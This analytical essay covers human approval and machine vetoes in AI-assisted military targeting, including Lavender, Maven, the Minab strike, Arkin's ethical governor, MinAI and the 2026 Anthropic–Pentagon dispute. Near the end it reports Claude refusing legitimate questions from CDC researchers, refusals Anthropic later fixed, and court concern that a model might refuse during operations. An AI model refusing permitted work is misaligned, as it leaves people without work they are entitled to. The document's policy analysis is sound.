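5. **Assignment.** Software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel, and a person picks one.
6. **Strike.** A crew fires. With some weapons, someone can still call off the attack.

A person acts at every step, but the lawyers and the staff who estimate harm only advise the commander, who can reject their advice. The commander's approval is therefore the main second consent.

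Everyone in the chain also sees the target largely through one program, which saves a great deal of time. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. But a wrong database entry can now reach the analyst, the lawyer and the commander through the same program.

### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. According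 to Fortune (2024), the army had allowed assassinations only of senior Hamas operatives before October 7, 2023, and only after a thorough assessment.

Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a recommendation. One source quoted by Longreads (2024) called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives examples of people it misidentified, including one with the same name as a Hamas member and another who had inherited a militant's phone number.

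If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check only confirmed that the target was male, so it would have caught almost none of the errors described, such as marking a man who shared a militant's name.

The Israeli military disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants and describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said that the data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. These last two claims conflict less with the officers' account than they seem to, because the officers also described a person approving every strike. The main disagreement is over whether that review was serious.

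The often-repeated 20-second figure is thinly sourced. The original article attributes it to one source, though a later piece in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file could confirm or refute the figure, but the army has not published any.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Probasco reports that, in exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Exercises are easier than war because nobody shoots back and planners control what there is to find, but the difference in staff is too large to ignore.

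GZERO Media (2026) cites the reporter Katrina Manson, who says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Those models include Anthropic's Claude. Manson also thinks people are quietly losing their ability to verify targets as the process speeds up.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 within 38 days. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). These figures do not show how much of the speed came from software. Planners had chosen many of the early targets beforehand, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

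There is also little evidence that faster targeting protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced the software. Other changes at the time may explain the rise, but it still counts against the claim that AI had made strikes safer.

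### How long an approver has

The average time available for each target is the number of approvers on duty multiplied by the length of the period, divided by the number of targets.

| Pace | One approver on duty | Ten approvers on duty | Approvers needed on duty to give each target 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days (Iran war) | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 8 |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours (first day) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 21 |
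| 5,000 targets in 24 hours (Maven's reported capacity) | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 105 |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (Army goal) | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 500 |

Covering a full day in three shifts would take three times as many people as the last column shows. The row for the first day of the war is probably too pessimistic, because staff could have reviewed planned targets before the war started. At the actual pace of the war, spending half an hour on each target would have taken only about 24 people over three shifts, which a force of that size could surely find. The same review at the Army's goal would take 1,500 people.

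Requiring a second approver without adding staff can make review worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target gets ten minutes of reviewing time, reading the file takes two minutes, and each minute after that has a 10% chance of uncovering a mistake. One reviewer has eight minutes left after reading and misses 43% of mistakes (0.9⁸). Two reviewers with five minutes each have only six minutes left between them, because both must read the file, and they miss 53% (0.9⁶). The second reviewer helps only if the army adds reviewing time or gives the second reviewer different evidence.

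### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though some counts differ slightly. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November. Most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

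The school struck in Minab stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, satellite images showed new construction going back nearly a decade, and the school operated openly. Work on target lists that used to take hours now took minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that study the risk to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

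Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. These staff were therefore relying on the software for a check that Palantir did not think the software provided.

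Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated data. That account and Bloomberg's are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Semafor points out that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with earlier ones. Additional approvers reading the same file could all have approved the target in good faith, whereas one person who compared the photographs might have rejected it.

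Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He cared less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Checks after a strike can help forces learn, but they come too late for the people it harmed, such as the children at Minab.

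### Whether people say no to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

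People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among people who knew the most. A short training course might therefore lead a skeptical recruit to rely on AI too much. The difficulty of the task and how highly the adviser was praised also affected people's responses.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a setting closer to a drone strike. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random recommendation. When it disagreed with them, participants usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

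Neither experiment tested officers from a real targeting cell, who have more training and face legal consequences for mistakes. The participants in Holbrook's experiments were also unsure of their own memories, which makes deferring to someone else more reasonable, though an officer with 20 seconds to judge a blurred image is not in a much better position.

More accurate software may make approvers check less carefully. If checking a target properly takes 20 minutes and one proposal in ten is wrong, an approver finds a mistake after 200 minutes of work on average. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes more than 33 hours. Few people keep looking carefully for something they find only about once in a working week. An army could measure the effect by planting known mistakes among the proposals, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scans, and counting how many the approvers refuse.

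### Approval before the link fails

In Ukraine, jamming has moved human approval earlier in the attack. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, but jammers often cut the link during the last few hundred meters. Some drones now carry onboard software that tracks a vehicle the operator has marked on the screen and steers the drone into it even if the link is lost. This is known as terminal autonomy, although the Pentagon would class the drone as semi-autonomous.

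Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare for CSIS, estimated that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Requiring a live human decision until impact would eliminate most of that improvement.

In exchange, the operator can no longer change his mind after marking the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds, enough time for someone to walk about 25 meters. If jamming forces the operator to mark the target from two kilometers away, the approval is 72 seconds old at impact, and a pedestrian could have walked 100 meters. A second person watching the video could still consent before the operator marks the target, without interference from jamming near the target, but would see the same picture as the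 operator.

If jamming reaches far enough, the operator loses contact with the drone before he can see any target. He can then approve only an area rather than a specific target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon, as Russia's V2U reportedly already is.

An earlier human choice is also only as good as the information behind it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike, in which the missiles went where people had sent them.

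### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the story. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

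The doctrine also states that forces must avoid over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

The Pentagon responded that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The word "critical" also leaves open whether a human is in the loop for other decisions.

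Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when people fall behind. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks in a day and staff can review only 800. The other 200 wait if each attack needs approval, but they go ahead unreviewed if software starts attacks and people only monitor them. Monitoring would therefore be a much weaker safeguard with the same staff doing the same amount of work.

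### Consent that depends on the target

Requiring the same approval for every attack spends too much effort on easy cases and too little on hard ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* proposes a strict default with exceptions that states would agree on in advance. The paper, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that seeks limits on autonomous weapons, adapts a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

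| Level | Division of labor | Where they would permit it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere, as the default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Anywhere, as the default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Targets known and mapped in advance, or structured settings where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
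| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Possibly in defense of bases or vehicles with people in them |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned behavior, would move it back toward L1 and L2. As the officers described it, Lavender was at L3, but it marked people in their homes in a crowded territory, so it would meet neither condition for that level.

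Minab is a harder test for the proposal because the planners thought they were attacking a known, mapped military site, the kind of target for which the proposal relaxes control. The exception needs a limit on the age of the evidence, because otherwise an old map would satisfy it.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It proposes combining human supervision with limits on the weapon (its target types, area and running time) and on the environment, for example by using it only where there are no civilians. Tight limits could partly make up for weak supervision. An anti-ship weapon that operates for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea needs less supervision than a drone that spends an hour over a town.

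Military critics object to making the last human decision the main safeguard. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that people control autonomous weapons by designing them, giving them missions and choosing when and where to use them. In his view, a trained and certified staff exercises the necessary judgment during planning, as it does for other destructive munitions. He warns against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels, and prefers a checklist of restrictions for each mission to sweeping rules. He would use investigations after unintended attacks to hold commanders accountable.

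Deveraux argues convincingly that the last few seconds are a poor time to exercise judgment. The mistakes at Minab happened during planning, and another click just before launch would have changed nothing. But planning is a weaker safeguard when the weapon will meet targets that nobody has seen yet. Amoroso and Tamburrini call control at the planning stage alone "deeply problematic" among civilians and largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much can change between planning and impact. Deveraux is probably right about a ten-minute mission in an empty desert, but probably wrong about a 90-minute mission in a town.

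Graded consent would also let an army use its reviewers better. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours. If 100 of them are near homes, schools or hospitals, two people could each spend an hour on every one of those, and one person could spend 15 minutes on each of the rest. This would take 425 hours in total and give the risky targets four times as much review time.

Someone has to sort the targets first, though, and a target file that listed the school at Minab as a military compound would have put it among the targets for quick review. The sorting therefore needs a source other than the target file. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Palantir has added a similar check to Maven since the strike, and it has found some anomalies,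 according to one person familiar with the matter.

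## Machines that can veto a human decision to fire

In the war with Iran, software proposed targets and people approved them. A weapon could also reverse these roles, with a person ordering the attack and the weapon's software giving the second consent required to fire. Supporters argue that software doesn't panic and that a robot has no life to put ahead of a civilian's. So far such weapons exist mainly as prototypes and simulations. Fighter jets already carry a system that takes control away from the pilot, but only to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

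### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known design between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon.

1. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
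2. **Prohibitions.** It compares the statements with a list of forbidding rules. Some come from the laws of war and apply to every mission, and others come from the rules of engagement for one mission. If any forbidding rule applies, the weapon does not fire.
3. **Obligation.** At least one rule must also require the attack, for example an instruction to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the weapon holds fire even if nothing forbids the shot.
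4. **Collateral damage.** The governor tries each weapon and release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected harm. It then compares that harm with the target's importance on a scale of one to five. A target rated two justifies low collateral damage but not medium, while a target rated five justifies even high damage. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left it blocks the attack.
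5. **Report.** When the governor blocks an attack, it tells the operator which rule was responsible, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

A second component, the "responsibility advisor" described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), records who accepted responsibility for what. Before a mission, the operator enters his military ID number and the date of his last training. He reads every rule that could require the weapon to fire and accepts each one separately, then reads any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name. The people who write the rules and those who translate them into code also take on responsibility.

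### Who can overrule the governor

A human can override the governor either way, but forcing an attack is much harder than stopping one. One person can stop an attack immediately from the console without reading anything. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people with separate coded authorizations, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. Neither authorization may originate on the vehicle that carries the weapon. The operator must also read and check off an explanation of each rule he is about to break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

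Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forcing an attack that the system has blocked, and suggest it may be wise to leave out the override so that the system can err only by not firing. They kept the override as a possibility because of the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt.

It is sensible to require two people to fire and only one to stop, but the operator's immediate superior is a weak choice for the second person. He may have given the order that the governor blocked, and he will often be seeing the same information as the operator. A lawyer or an officer from another unit would be more independent, though harder to reach in time.

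The design is also less strict when an operator controls the weapon directly. The system displays a warning about the rules he would break, but he can override it alone by pulling the trigger a second time.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator, using a drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited strikes near cultural landmarks. The scenario was based on a real case from 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

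In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital. It found one that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might have died.

The simulations showed that the logic ran and gave the intended answers. The simulator supplied the targets and landmarks, so the simulations did not test whether a drone can recognize a funeral. The researchers also made up the weapons' effects. The design assumes that robots will eventually identify targets accurately and estimate the certainty of each identification. The first test of the responsibility advisor was even simpler: a researcher posed as an inexperienced user and checked that the right rules appeared on the screen. This does not show that real operators would act on those rules.

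*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the governor leaves the hardest problem unsolved. Before any rule can help, the robot has to distinguish people who are protected, such as a soldier who has laid down his weapon, from people who are not, such as a civilian who joins the fighting.

The earlier shootdowns suggest that a veto of this kind is useful when the machine has more accurate data than the crew. A governor that relied on the Patriot computer would have allowed the launch, because that computer had misidentified the British Tornado as a missile. On USS Vincennes, a governor that checked the crew's reports against the ship's recorded altitude data might have blocked the launch.

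### A veto for marked hospitals only

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz think that Arkin's governor attempts too much. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), they propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which covers only what is plainly forbidden. A person chooses the target and orders the strike. If the weapon unexpectedly detects a protected site, someone surrendering, or a protected symbol such as a red cross, it follows a failsafe instruction instead of the order. They contrast this with "MaxAI", their term for systems like Arkin's that must also work out when an attack is justified.

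A MinAI weapon never starts an attack, so most of its errors would be cancelling strikes that should have gone ahead. Its failsafe still needs careful design, because a missile diverted from a hospital has to land somewhere else.

The argument for MinAI rests on how often attackers make honest mistakes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. Human error explained the vast majority, with attackers either missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking them for fighters. In 2015, for example, American forces struck a hospital in Afghanistan run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, although the hospital had reported its location and was on the military's no-strike list. The strike was launched at short notice to defend troops on the ground,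 the situation in which staff are least likely to check such a list.

Ordinary image-recognition software has found red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, and Australian companies have tried similar software on people with white flags or raised hands. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the software fails. A more basic problem is that many pilots use infrared sensors, which may not show a colored marking, and dust or darkness can hide it from other cameras. A weapon that relied on the same sensors would miss the same markings.

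Galliott and Scholz would therefore also load the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites into the weapon. A red-cross detector would not have protected the school at Minab, which had no red cross to detect. A map of protected sites might have stopped the missiles if it had come from a better source than the outdated target file.

Devitt and colleagues suggest Whiteflag, a communications standard that lets aid organizations and others announce protected sites in messages that nobody can alter. Software could check who sent a message before relying on it. Whiteflag had reached level five of nine on a common scale of technical readiness, so it worked but still needed testing in realistic operations. Its advantage over adding another approver to the targeting cell is that it provides information from the people at the site.

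A less restrictive approach gives operators better information but does not stop them from firing. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes one such tool, Athena AI, an Australian system that identifies people and objects that forces may not attack. Its developers had in mind targets such as a vehicle moving through a town, where the danger to bystanders changes from moment to moment.

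### The machine that pulls up fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, overrides pilots of the F-16 and F-35. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to work out whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Aerospace Testing International, it first prompts the pilot to act, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft to safety and hands control back. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, says the recovery begins "at the last instant".

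AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a foreign trainee who had lost consciousness in a hard turn or similar maneuver (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which would avert nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

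Pilots have good reasons to accept this machine, but those reasons would not carry over to a weapon. The ground does not move or disguise itself, and no pilot wants to hit it. Because the system acts only at the last moment, it rarely interferes with ordinary flying, and an unnecessary recovery usually does little more than spoil a maneuver. A machine that can veto a weapon's firing has to deal with an enemy who is trying to fool it and an officer who sincerely wants to fire.

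The closest equivalent would be a weapon that checks its aim point against a map of hospitals just before release. Like Auto GCAS, it would compare positions and would not need to judge anyone's intentions. But a map of hospitals would go out of date much faster than a map of mountains, and an enemy can fake GPS signals.

### When people override the refusals

A veto that people can easily override may do very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers order 1,000 attacks and 50 of them, or 5%, are wrongful. The machine misses 10% of the wrongful orders, so five get through, or 0.5% of all orders. But if officers override 80% of the 45 correct refusals, another 36 wrongful attacks go ahead. That makes 41 wrongful attacks, or 4.1%, which is not much better than the 5% without the machine.

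Officers would have some excuse for overriding the machine. If it also refuses 5% of the 950 valid orders, it produces about 48 false refusals and 45 correct ones, so officers will learn to expect more than half of its refusals to be wrong. The last row of the table assumes that a superior must also approve each override, and that the superior approves half of the wrongful requests and 90% of the valid ones.

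| Invented example, per 1,000 orders | Wrongful attacks carried out | Valid attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 50 | 0 |
| Machine veto, no override | 5 | 48 |
| One officer overrides 80% of refusals | 41 | 10 |
| Override also needs a superior's approval | 23 | 13 |

The second signature nearly halves the number of wrongful attacks and blocks only about three more valid ones. This result assumes that the superior is fairly good at spotting bad requests. If he approves everything, the last row becomes identical to the one above it.

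Devitt and colleagues describe protective AI as a safety net that takes nothing away from what a human would do. That may be too optimistic, because people who expect a machine to catch their mistakes may check less carefully. If wrongful orders rose from 50 to 80 per 1,000 and officers still overrode 80% of refusals, about 66 wrongful attacks would go ahead, compared with 50 without the machine. In this example, the machine leads to more wrongful attacks once wrongful orders exceed about 61 per 1,000.

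MinAI would refuse far less often. Suppose that five of the 50 wrongful orders involve a marked hospital or someone surrendering, and that the weapon refuses four of them and one valid order. Four of its five refusals are correct, so officers have reason to take them seriously. But even if officers never override a refusal, 46 wrongful attacks still go ahead.

The harm from a false refusal also varies with the weapon. A veto is easier to justify on a bomb meant for a bridge, which an aircraft can often attack again the next day, than on a weapon used for self-defense.

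### Enemies who imitate hospitals

If weapons turn away from red crosses, an enemy has a reason to paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Doing so is perfidy, a war crime in which fighters pretend to have protected status, but some armies will do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz reply that the Red Cross could confirm which sites are real, and that wide-area surveillance might detect new markings as they appear.

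The main safeguard against fake symbols is that the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* ones. Planners who have concluded that a marking is fake can record it in advance, and the weapon will ignore it. This stops the enemy from using a known fake twice. It also lets planners switch off the veto for any target they choose, as part of the ordinary targeting process, where no machine reviews the decision. A dishonest or careless planner could list a real hospital's symbol as fake. The rule would be safer if marking a symbol as fake required a second person, as overriding a blocked attack does in Arkin's design.

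An enemy might also alter an image in ways that people would not notice. In one experiment, researchers stuck markings resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and an image classifier read every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign. The same method could hide a red cross from a weapon, or make it detect one that people can't see. When another team repeated the test with software that locates an object in a scene before classifying it, the software recognized the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz take some comfort from this but say that more research is needed. They want to publish MinAI's code and training images so that outsiders can find its weaknesses, but publication would also let an enemy practice against it.

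### Putting a number on proportionality

The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Arkin's governor turns this into a table of target importance and collateral damage. A computer can easily do the calculation once it has the two numbers, but deciding that a convoy rates a two for importance is difficult, and a person did that before the drone took off. In the simulation, that rating allowed an attack that might kill the people in the taxi. The governor would have blocked the attack if the rating had been one.

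Simple prohibitions can instead protect too much. The rule that saved the cemetery covered any identified target close to a cultural landmark, so fighters could have parked a rocket launcher there and fired it in safety. Under the law, a protected building can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes, but it can be hard to tell whether they are doing so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that the status of such objects depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that general target profiles capture badly. It adds that a person's status can change rapidly just before a strike.

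The law professor Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics compare machines with an idealized soldier. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that bias, stress and anger distort human judgment in combat so badly that machines will eventually follow the law better than people do. He may be right about identifying targets, where accuracy can be measured. But people disagree about what is proportionate, so there is no agreed standard for measuring a machine's proportionality judgments. MinAI avoids this problem by leaving those judgments to humans.

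### Small changes to an ethical robot

The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield warned in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) that a robot that can protect a person has to predict what will harm that person, and that somebody can use the same prediction to cause the harm. In three experiments, they started with a robot that helped a player in a simple game. With small modifications, one version competed with the player and another used its knowledge against him. They concluded that engineering alone can't prevent misuse and that laws are also needed.

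Software that recognizes hospitals in order to spare them could also guide a missile to one. Devitt and colleagues mention evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked protected medical facilities, and such an attacker would welcome an accurate map of them. Whiteflag addresses this by letting organizations encrypt their messages so that only parties they trust can read them, which helps only if those parties keep the information to themselves.

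Arkin's governor would be easy to disable from the inside, because each of its rules can be set to inactive. The design requires two-key permission to change the rules taken from the laws of war, so one rogue technician should not be able to remove the protection for hospitals. But a government could order both key holders to remove it.

### Whether a machine should refuse an order

Arkin and colleagues ask whether a robot has a right, or even a duty, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They reason that soldiers must obey only lawful orders. But a soldier who refuses can explain himself to a court, which can punish him if he was wrong. Heller's account fits a refusal better. He holds that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because they carry out rules that people wrote earlier. On that view, a refusal is a disagreement between the officer who wants to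 fire and the people who wrote the rules, who are not there to see the target.

A more recent argument, in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), concerns mercy. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to, so a soldier can spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows, even if they followed the law better than people do.

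This objection has little force against MinAI, since the human remains free to hold fire and the machine can only add reasons not to shoot. It is much stronger against Arkin's governor when the robot works alone. Before the mission, the requirement that some rule oblige the attack is an extra restraint. But once the robot finds a target that meets every condition, the rule requires it to fire, and an enemy gets mercy only if someone at the console intervenes.

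Modern language models can also refuse requests, and some already help with military targeting. Arkin kept machine learning out of the governor's ethical components so that officers could read the rules before a mission and know what the machine would block. A language model's refusals come mostly from training, so nobody can learn them in advance by reading a set of rules. They also have less effect, because the model does not control the missile. If a model in a system like Maven declined to rank a target, the staff could rank it by hand.

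Other machines would judge the person firing instead of the target. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a simulation of an AI that locks a gun when a malevolent person tries to use it on innocent people, and that permits the police to stop him. A military version would have to recognize bad intentions in its own chain of command, which is far harder than recognizing a red cross. Proposals for AI forces that refuse to take part in a coup face the same difficulty.

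Somebody also has to answer for a refusal that gets soldiers killed. Arkin's design assigns responsibility more clearly when two people override the governor, because it names them and sends the record to lawyers. An officer who accepts a mistaken refusal leaves no comparable record, so he has a strong reason to go along with the machine even when he thinks it is wrong. Hegseth's counter-drone memo creates the opposite incentive by making officials sign for their refusals. A fairer log would record every refusal along with what the machine had detected, and investigators would review the refusals people accepted as well as those they overrode. Whoever wrote the rule would then have to explain it if it kept blocking lawful shots.

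## Limits set by a supplier and by Congress in 2026

The rules in Arkin's governor are built into the weapon, and the government that owns the weapon can switch them off. Limits can also come from outside the armed forces. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set some by contract, and a Senate committee tried to set others by law.

### What Anthropic asked for

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The fullest public record of the dispute over it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

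In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do.

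The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it, so only Claude's own training could have stopped a commander who ignored the limits.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic wanted more than usage limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits. Amodei has said that the limits concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against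 Pentagon Blacklisting*.

A standing ban takes effect when the military chooses its software, long before a battle. Requiring an officer to phone for permission during an operation would add a true second consent, but it would work badly. The person answering would know much less about the target than the officer, and the engagement window might close before anyone answered. The software would still work without permission, so the officer would have to choose between breaking the contract and losing the target.

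### The supply-chain label and the lawsuits

On February 24, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally issued the label under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the label in separate courts.

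| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27: label unlawful | September 25: label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the label | Label in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

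Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the danger of a refusal in combat. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. As evidence, the majority pointed to researchers at one agency whose questions Claude would not answer, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms. The dissenting judge thought the statute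 required malicious intent.

Both pieces of evidence look weaker if they are the incidents Lin describes. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

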